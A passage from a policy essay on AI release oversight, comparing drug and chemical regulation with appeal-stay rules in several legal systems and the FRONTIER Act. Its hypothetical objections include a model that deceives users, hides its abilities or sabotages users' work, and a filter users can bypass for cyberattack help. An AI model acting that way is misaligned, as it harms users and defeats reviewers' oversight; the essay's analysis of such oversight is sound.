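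Reviews became faster again without any change of default. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency agreed to targets for finishing reviews. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. This helps the case for the blocking default, since it suggests that money and staff can remove much of the delay while companies still have to wait for an answer.

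### Chemicals before and after 2016

American chemicals law offers a cleaner comparison than drug law. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The EPA could extend the review to 180 days, but if it took no action by the end of the review, the company could begin production.

The EPA was in a weak position to object because it generally had to show that a chemical might pose a risk before it could require testing, and it often lacked the test results it needed to show this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15 per cent of notices included any health or safety test data. By then the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of roughly 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals that companies had submitted.

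A 2016 reform reversed the default. The EPA must now make a finding on each new chemical before a company can start manufacturing it. If the agency finds the chemical unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk, the company can go ahead. If the agency has too little information, it must restrict the chemical, usually until the company provides more. If the review is late, the company can get its fee back, but it still has to wait.

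Delays grew almost immediately. The EPA said that about 600 cases were waiting by January 2017, around twice the normal number, and announced in August that it had cleared the excess. But GAO found in 2023 that the agency had typically finished fewer than 10 per cent of reviews within 90 days from 2017 to 2022. GAO blamed the delays partly on poor workforce planning. Some reviews also took longer because companies sent in new information during the review.

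Under the 1976 law, a company could have started making many of these chemicals while the EPA was still reviewing them, but the new law made it wait. The reform therefore did what its supporters wanted, but at a substantial cost to companies whose chemicals turned out to be harmless. GAO counted late reviews but not injuries, so its figures can't show whether the wait was worth it.

The reform also gives reason to doubt that a blocking default alone will produce better evidence. Congress did not require a standard set of tests with every notice, so companies could still submit very little data, and the EPA could estimate a chemical's effects from those of similar chemicals. The threat of delay gave companies a reason to provide what the EPA asked for, but the EPA had to know what to ask for and have the staff to review it.

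### Decisions made just before a deadline

Deadlines can cause mistakes even when missing one doesn't put a product on sale. Daniel Carpenter, co-author of the paper on an FDA for AI, studied this with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in 2008. They found that after the FDA accepted review targets of ten months for most new drugs and six for priority ones, approvals clustered in the weeks before each target date.

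Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the near-deadline group, and the odds of a later "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label, were 4.4 times as high. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the estimates were very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

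The FDA disputed Carpenter's data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* reports that Carpenter admitted to mistakes the agency had pointed out, but said that the FDA's records also contained errors and that the conclusions still held. In the corrected figures, 88 drugs approved near deadlines between 1993 and 2005 had a 15 per cent chance of serious safety problems later. That is about 13 drugs, so moving a few from one group to the other could change the result noticeably.

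In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues published a longer analysis, which also found that time limits were associated with worse safety outcomes. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli challenged that analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. Lanthier and Nardinelli worked at the FDA, which had a stake in the answer but also knew its records better than anyone.

Even a clean correlation would not prove that haste caused the problems. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so they may reach the deadline more often and also turn out worse. The study is best treated as moderate evidence that deadlines make reviewers less careful, and critics have found errors in the researchers' work.

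If a blocking rule gives an official a week or two to decide, an official who faces complaints from a large company may dismiss a sound objection on the last day just to meet the deadline. The official could avoid this by taking one short extension and publishing the reason for it. An advisory default with a deadline, such as the one in the American AI Security Act, has a different weakness. A developer could release the model if the NSA's reviewers took too long, however careful they were.

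### Differences between drugs, chemicals and AI models

The delay figures are a poor guide for AI. A company that waited 30 months to sell a drug usually still had years of patent protection, and since 1984 it has been able to recover some of the patent time lost in review. A frontier model would be obsolete after 30 months. Even the EPA's 90 days would be a serious delay for a developer whose rivals are only a few months behind. Reviews under a blocking rule for AI would have to be far faster than any the FDA or the EPA has achieved, or the rule would effectively ban the version under review.

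A slow regulator would also add proportionally more delay for AI than it did for drugs. Drug trials take years, so the agency's own decision is a small part of the total delay. Developers can run many safety tests on a model in weeks, so the wait for an official ruling could easily be the longest part.

Drug and chemical regulators also judge the evidence themselves. An FDA reviewer who objects to a drug works for the agency that decides whether to approve it. In most proposals for AI, a private reviewer would raise the objection and a government official would decide, so a referral could get lost between the two.

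Enforcement is also easier for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell observe that American health insurers act almost as a second regulator because they pay only for recognised treatments from licensed providers, so an unapproved drug has a small market. Nothing similar limits the use of an unapproved model whose weights are on a foreign website, and many users would not know or care that a reviewer had objected to it.

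Finally, Kelsey had evidence from abroad, which an AI reviewer may not have. Thalidomide was already on sale in West Germany, Britain and many other countries, so the evidence of nerve damage and birth defects came from patients there while the hold protected Americans. Developers usually release a hosted model in many countries at once, so a hold may leave no public use anywhere to learn from. METR relied partly on Claude Opus 4.6's record in public use when it judged the risk from that model to be low. For a model on hold, reviewers would have to rely instead on further testing, limited release to selected users, or rivals' models, which may behave differently.

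## Whether a model may be deployed while an appeal is pending

After an official rules on an objection, the losing side may appeal. The appeal can easily last longer than a frontier model remains its developer's best product, so whether the developer may deploy the model in the meantime can matter more than who eventually wins. Lawyers treat this as a question about stays, which suspend a decision while someone challenges it. A judge has to grant some stays, while others take effect automatically when the appeal begins.

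A stay suspends the official's decision during the appeal, which helps whoever lost. If the official upheld the objection, a stay lets the developer release the model. If the official overrode it and the reviewer has a right to appeal, a stay blocks the release.

The effect of suspending a ruling during an appeal depends on the default. If objections are advisory by default, suspending a decision to uphold one lets the developer release the model. If objections block release by default, the release was already on hold before the official ruled, so suspending the ruling may only restore the hold. A law with a blocking default therefore has to state separately whether the hold continues during an appeal.

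### What the status quo is

Courts often justify a stay as preserving the status quo, usually the state of affairs before the disputed order. For an AI model, the status quo depends on how far the release has gone.

If the developer has not released the model, preserving the status quo means keeping it unreleased. The developer loses sales and some of its lead, but nobody loses a service they relied on. If the objection proves sound, the public will not have been exposed to the fault.

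If the model is in limited release to, say, 200 companies, those companies keep their access during the appeal and nobody else gets any. The developer still earns some money, and the appeal body gets some evidence from real use. This arrangement suits an objection about misuse by anonymous members of the public, but it works much less well when the objection is that the model deceives its users, because the 200 companies would be at risk.

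If the model is in general use, preserving the status quo means keeping it available. Withdrawing it would disrupt people who have built their work around it, as the June order against Fable 5 did. The disruption is smaller if the developer can move users back to the previous model.

Preserving the status quo during an appeal rewards a developer that releases quickly. Under the advisory default, a developer could release a model on Monday despite an unresolved objection, then appeal if an official upheld the objection on Friday. The model would already be in general use, and the developer could ask the court to keep it available during the appeal. The law could prevent this by defining the status quo as the situation on the day the reviewer filed the objection. A developer could still release a model over an objection, but it would have to withdraw the model during any appeal it brought.

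An appeal about open weights has to happen before publication to protect anyone, because afterward there is no useful status quo left to preserve. An order could stop the developer from offering new downloads. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would also bind anyone who knew about it and acted with the developer, but not someone who had already downloaded the weights and worked alone.

The bill from the U.S. House of Representatives makes it easier for a regulator to hold back a model's weights while leaving the hosted service running. It lists releasing the weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment, so the weights can still count as unreleased even when the hosted model is in general use.

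Internal use needs a separate answer, since staff may be using a model that the public has never seen. If nothing changes during the appeal, they could keep using it to build its successor, which may be the danger the reviewer objected to. Stopping all internal use could prevent them from fixing the fault. An order under the FRONTIER Act could be limited to particular people or purposes, so the Secretary of Commerce could ban work on a successor and still allow safety tests. The bill also doesn't count giving a model to outsiders as deployment if the main purpose is to evaluate it, so reviewers could keep testing under an order that stopped only deployment.

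### British and German rules

Under British safety law, whether an order stays in force during an appeal depends on the kind of order. Section 24 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, *Appeal against improvement or prohibition notice*, lets a business appeal to an employment tribunal. According to Wigan Council's *Appealing against a Notice*, the business has 21 days to do so. An improvement notice requires the business to fix a breach of the law by a set date, and an appeal suspends it until the tribunal decides or the business withdraws the appeal. A prohibition notice stops an activity that an inspector believes could cause serious injury, and an appeal suspends it only from the time the tribunal orders the suspension.

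An order over a model that helps people make pathogens would be like a prohibition notice, and it seems right for it to stay in force during an appeal. A demand for missing test records is closer to an improvement notice, which British law suspends on appeal. Copying that rule here would be a mistake, because a developer could then release the model without ever having shown the records to anyone. The rule makes more sense for a factory that is already running than for a product nobody has used yet.

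Automatic suspension also rewards delay. *Notice of appeal*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, discusses requests for the tribunal to put an appeal on hold until a related prosecution ends. This causes no difficulty with a prohibition notice, which stays in force. But an improvement notice is suspended during the appeal, so the hazard persists in the meantime, possibly beyond the deadline for fixing it.

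In Germany, suspension is the general rule. Gesetze im Internet's *VwGO* (2026), the government's online text of the code of administrative court procedure, provides that an objection or a court challenge suspends an official decision. The main exceptions are:

- demands for taxes, charges and costs;
- police measures that cannot wait;
- cases that another statute exempts;
- cases in which the authority specially orders immediate enforcement.

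An authority that orders immediate enforcement must give written reasons, unless it is taking an emergency measure against a threat to, for example, life, health or property. The court can then restore the suspension fully or partly, attach conditions, require financial security or set a time limit. It can also revise its decision at any time, and in urgent cases the presiding judge can decide alone.

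Applied to AI, this rule would let a developer keep a model on the market during an appeal unless the regulator explained why the restriction could not wait. Explaining this would be a modest burden, and judges could check the explanation within days.

The German rule also covers a third party who challenges a permission granted to someone else. In principle, the challenge suspends the permission. If AI law copied this, a reviewer could appeal against an official's override and the hold would continue, making the objection close to a veto again. However, the German code removes the suspension for third-party challenges to federal transport routes and mobile phone networks, and it lets other statutes do the same, particularly for decisions that affect investment or jobs.

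An override of an AI objection should likewise take effect at once in most cases. Open weights are the exception, because they cannot be recalled after publication if the reviewer wins the appeal. A short pause, perhaps a week, would give the reviewer time to ask a court for a stay.

### EU and American rules

Filing a lawsuit in the EU courts does not suspend the disputed act. Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the court suspend the act if it thinks the circumstances require it. The applicant has to show a plausible case and an urgent need, and purely financial losses usually do not count as urgent because the courts regard them as reparable. If the European Commission ordered a developer to withdraw a model under the AI Act, the model would therefore probably stay off the European market while the developer sued.

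American judges use four factors. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), which FindLaw reproduces, a man from Cameroon asked a court to stay his deportation while it considered his case. The Supreme Court held that a judge should ask:

1. whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it is likely to win;
2. whether it will suffer irreparable injury without a stay;
3. whether a stay would substantially injure the other parties;
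4. where the public interest lies.

The first two factors matter most, and the last two merge when the government is the opposing party. Nobody has a right to a stay, even if the injury would be irreparable. Courts still use the test, though its results are hard to predict. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, quotes Justice Gorsuch's restatement of it in a 2024 case and notes that the Supreme Court rarely explains its emergency rulings.

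A developer's best argument would probably be that delay causes irreparable injury. The government usually doesn't compensate companies for sales lost to a regulatory order, and the developer could not regain its lead over rivals. But the Court held in *Nken* that deportation, though a serious burden, is not irreparable in itself, since a person who wins the case can return. Similarly, a developer that wins its appeal can still release its model later. If the government had plausible evidence of a catastrophic risk, the developer would probably lose on the public interest as well.

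The opinion also explains that before 1996, courts lost the power to hear a deportation appeal once the person had left the country, so the law automatically stayed most deportations during the appeal. Congress then allowed appeals to continue after departure and removed the automatic stay, which had been necessary only because deportation would have ended the appeal. By that reasoning, a developer should not publish a model's weights until the appeal is decided, but a restriction on a hosted model can take effect during the appeal, provided that the appeal is quick enough for winning it to still matter.

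### Orders and hearings under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act follows the EU and American pattern. An order would take effect when the Secretary served it on the developer, and a lawsuit would not suspend it. Violating the order could cost the developer up to $10 million a day. A leading developer might earn that much each day from a new model, but a wilful violation could also bring up to ten years in prison.

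Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the danger was too imminent for that, the Secretary could act first, but would have to explain why in writing and promptly offer the chance to fix the problem afterwards. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it. The developer could apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days.

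Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 0 and the developer asks for a hearing on day 3. The Secretary must decide by day 33. The provisional order then ends by day 40 unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order, which would run until day 130. If the developer had waited until day 10 to ask, the Secretary would have had until day 40 to decide, and the provisional order would have ended on day 45.

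If the developer asks for a hearing, the bill allows a final order only after the Secretary has decided on the hearing. If the Secretary had not decided by day 45, the restriction would lapse, and the Secretary could not simply impose it again.

No court could review the provisional order until there is a final one, except on claims that the Act or the Secretary's authority under it is unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose 40 days or more before any judge considered whether the order was justified. After that, only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could hear the case, and it would have to set a schedule within ten days and move as fast as possible.

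The bill would also make a stay hard to get. The court could suspend a final order only if it found the same faults that would justify overturning it. A judge applying the *Nken* factors needs to find only that the developer is likely to win, and can leave the full decision for later. In *Nken*, the government argued for a rule that would have made judges decide the merits before granting a stay, and the Court replied that the result "does not remotely look like a stay." The relevant passage of the statute in that case did not mention stays, but the FRONTIER Act does, so a court would have less room to interpret the limit as not applying to them.

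The Secretary's power would therefore be strong for about six weeks and weaker afterwards, since every renewal needs a fresh finding. Six weeks without review by a judge is hard to justify for a model already in general use. It is easier to accept for an unreleased model, but Congress could still let a judge apply the *Nken* factors from the first day.

### Anthropic's court option

One option Anthropic offers policymakers is to require the agency to go to court for any remedy. Under that rule alone, a developer could keep a model on the market during the lawsuit unless the judge ordered otherwise. For imminent catastrophic risks, Anthropic suggests that courts could hear the case on a fast track, or that the agency could impose a provisional remedy that would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic doesn't propose a length for that period.

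Both this option and the FRONTIER Act would let the government act first, with a restriction that expires. Under the Act, the Secretary can extend the restriction by issuing a final order, and the developer has to persuade a court to remove it. Under Anthropic's option, the agency needs a court to agree to an extension. A slow court would therefore hurt the developer under the Act and the regulator under Anthropic's option.

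Anthropic's version offers more protection against a politically motivated Secretary. Its weakness is that a judge with no technical staff might have only a few weeks to rule on a dispute such as whether a model was hiding its abilities. The law could reduce this problem by letting the judge keep the restriction in force if the agency is likely to win. Otherwise, the restriction might lapse only because the evidence was too complicated to assess in time.

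### One dispute under three rules

Suppose a reviewer reports that users can easily bypass the filter that stops a hosted model from helping with cyberattacks. On day 0, the planned release date, an official upholds the objection and orders the developer to hold the model back. The developer appeals on day 5, and a tribunal rules on day 75. The table compares a hold that lasts throughout the appeal, a hold that the appeal suspends, and a hold that lapses after 45 days.

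| Day | Event | Automatic hold | No hold during the appeal | Hold lapses after 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Official upholds the objection | Unreleased | Unreleased | Unreleased |
| 5 | Developer appeals | Unreleased | Release goes ahead | Unreleased |
| 45 | No ruling yet | Unreleased | On sale for 40 days | Release goes ahead |
| 60 | Developer has a new model ready | Unreleased | On sale for 55 days | On sale for 15 days |
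| 75 | Tribunal rules | Held for 75 days | On sale for 70 days | On sale for 30 days |

If the tribunal finds that the official was wrong, the developer has lost 75 days under the automatic hold, five days with no hold, and 45 days under the hold that lapses. At a hypothetical $10 million a day, those delays cost $750 million, $50 million and $450 million respectively. If the official was right, the public has had a faulty model for 70 days with no hold, 30 days under the hold that lapses, and not at all under the automatic hold.

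The lapse looks like a natural compromise, but the arithmetic doesn't support it directly. Let *q* be the chance that the objection is sound, *c* the cost of a day's needless delay, and *e* the expected harm from a day of public use if the objection is sound. Holding the model for one more day is worthwhile if

*q* · *e* > (1 − *q*) · *c*

With *q* at 10 per cent and *c* at $10 million, *e* has to exceed $90 million a day. If *e* is above that on day 44, it will still be on day 46 unless somebody has learned something new. A fixed time limit makes sense mainly because it makes officials and judges decide faster.

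The 45-day limit should therefore exclude delays caused by the developer. If the developer takes three weeks to answer the tribunal's questions, those weeks should not count. The two exceptions in the middle view's procedure should also apply on appeal, so that a hold continues if the developer is withholding agreed access or a second reviewer has confirmed the fault.

### Appeals and release cycles

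Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 came out 60 days apart in the summer of 2026. A 45-day order against the first would have covered three quarters of its time as the newest Opus model. A 90-day final order after that would have brought the total to 135 days, more than twice the gap between the two releases. A developer in this position may not appeal, because it would have a newer model on sale by the time it won.

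The same is true for a regulator when an appeal suspends its order. In the example, the developer sells the disputed model for 55 days before its successor is ready. By the time the tribunal rules against the developer on day 75, many users may already have moved to the new model, so the ruling may have little practical effect.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the damage, since a model can keep earning money after a better one appears. The new model may also share the old one's fault, in which case the ruling still matters. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order restricting a model would also apply to any modified version the developer made and to later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, unless the order provided otherwise.

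This would also let an order against one model delay a whole product line. Even if the developer had fixed the fault in a successor, it would have to apply to have the order lifted for that successor, and could wait 14 days for an answer. The Secretary could avoid much of this delay by limiting each order to models with the same fault.

An appeal over a frontier model probably needs a first ruling within about two weeks to be useful to either side. A court might manage this by following the German rules, which let one judge decide an urgent request and let the court change the decision later. Quick rulings would contain more mistakes, but if the court can correct them within a month, they are better than careful rulings that come after the model is obsolete.

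### Staged access, tighter safeguards and monitoring

Besides full release and a complete hold, a tribunal could allow staged access, in which the developer serves a limited group of users during the appeal, such as companies whose identity it has checked. Suppose this keeps 40 per cent of the benefit of full release and 5 per cent of the risk. Suppose also that the appeal takes 75 days, delay costs $10 million a day and the objection has an even chance of being sound. The table gives the expected loss for three values of *h*, the expected harm from full release during the appeal if the objection is sound.

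| *h* | Full release | Staged access | Complete hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $500 million | $475 million | $750 million |
| $10 billion | $5 billion | $700 million | $750 million |
| $100 billion | $50 billion | $2.95 billion | $750 million |

Staged access does best when the possible harm is serious but not extreme. This result depends heavily on the assumption that staged access leaves only 5 per cent of the risk in place. That might be reasonable for misuse by strangers, but if the objection is that a model sabotages its users' work, staged access could leave half of the risk in place. With *h* at $10 billion, the expected loss from staged access would then rise to $2.95 billion, and a complete hold would be much better.

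Access also tends to widen. If the developer adds customers every week, the model could be in general use by the time the tribunal rules, and recalling it would be as disruptive as if access had never been restricted. The developer should have to pass an agreed test, or get the tribunal's permission, before each expansion. It should also publish its criteria for choosing users, because early access is valuable and the developer could use it to favour its business partners.

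Tighter safeguards work best when the objection concerns a particular subject. In the example, the developer could release the model with a filter that refuses far more security questions, including some from legitimate users. The FRONTIER Act would allow an order that applies only while a specified safeguard is missing, so the developer could restore access by installing it. The dispute began because the first filter failed, so the reviewer should test the stricter one before release. Otherwise, the developer would be judging its own repair.

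Monitoring is the weakest of these measures by itself because it finds misuse only after the model has answered. If the developer can cut off access quickly, monitoring can stop an attacker who needs weeks of help, but not one who needs only a single answer giving away a dangerous method. During an appeal, monitoring is mainly useful as evidence. If the developer shared its records of attempted misuse with the reviewer every week, the tribunal could see whether the fault mattered in practice.

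None of these measures works for open weights, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its filters and run it without monitoring. For a model with both a hosted and a downloadable version, a tribunal could follow the German rules for some large infrastructure projects. Under those rules, a court weighing the consequences of letting work go ahead should normally suspend only the parts that would cause irreversible harm. The tribunal could let the developer offer the hosted version, with any safeguards needed to address the objection, but bar it from releasing the weights until the appeal is over.
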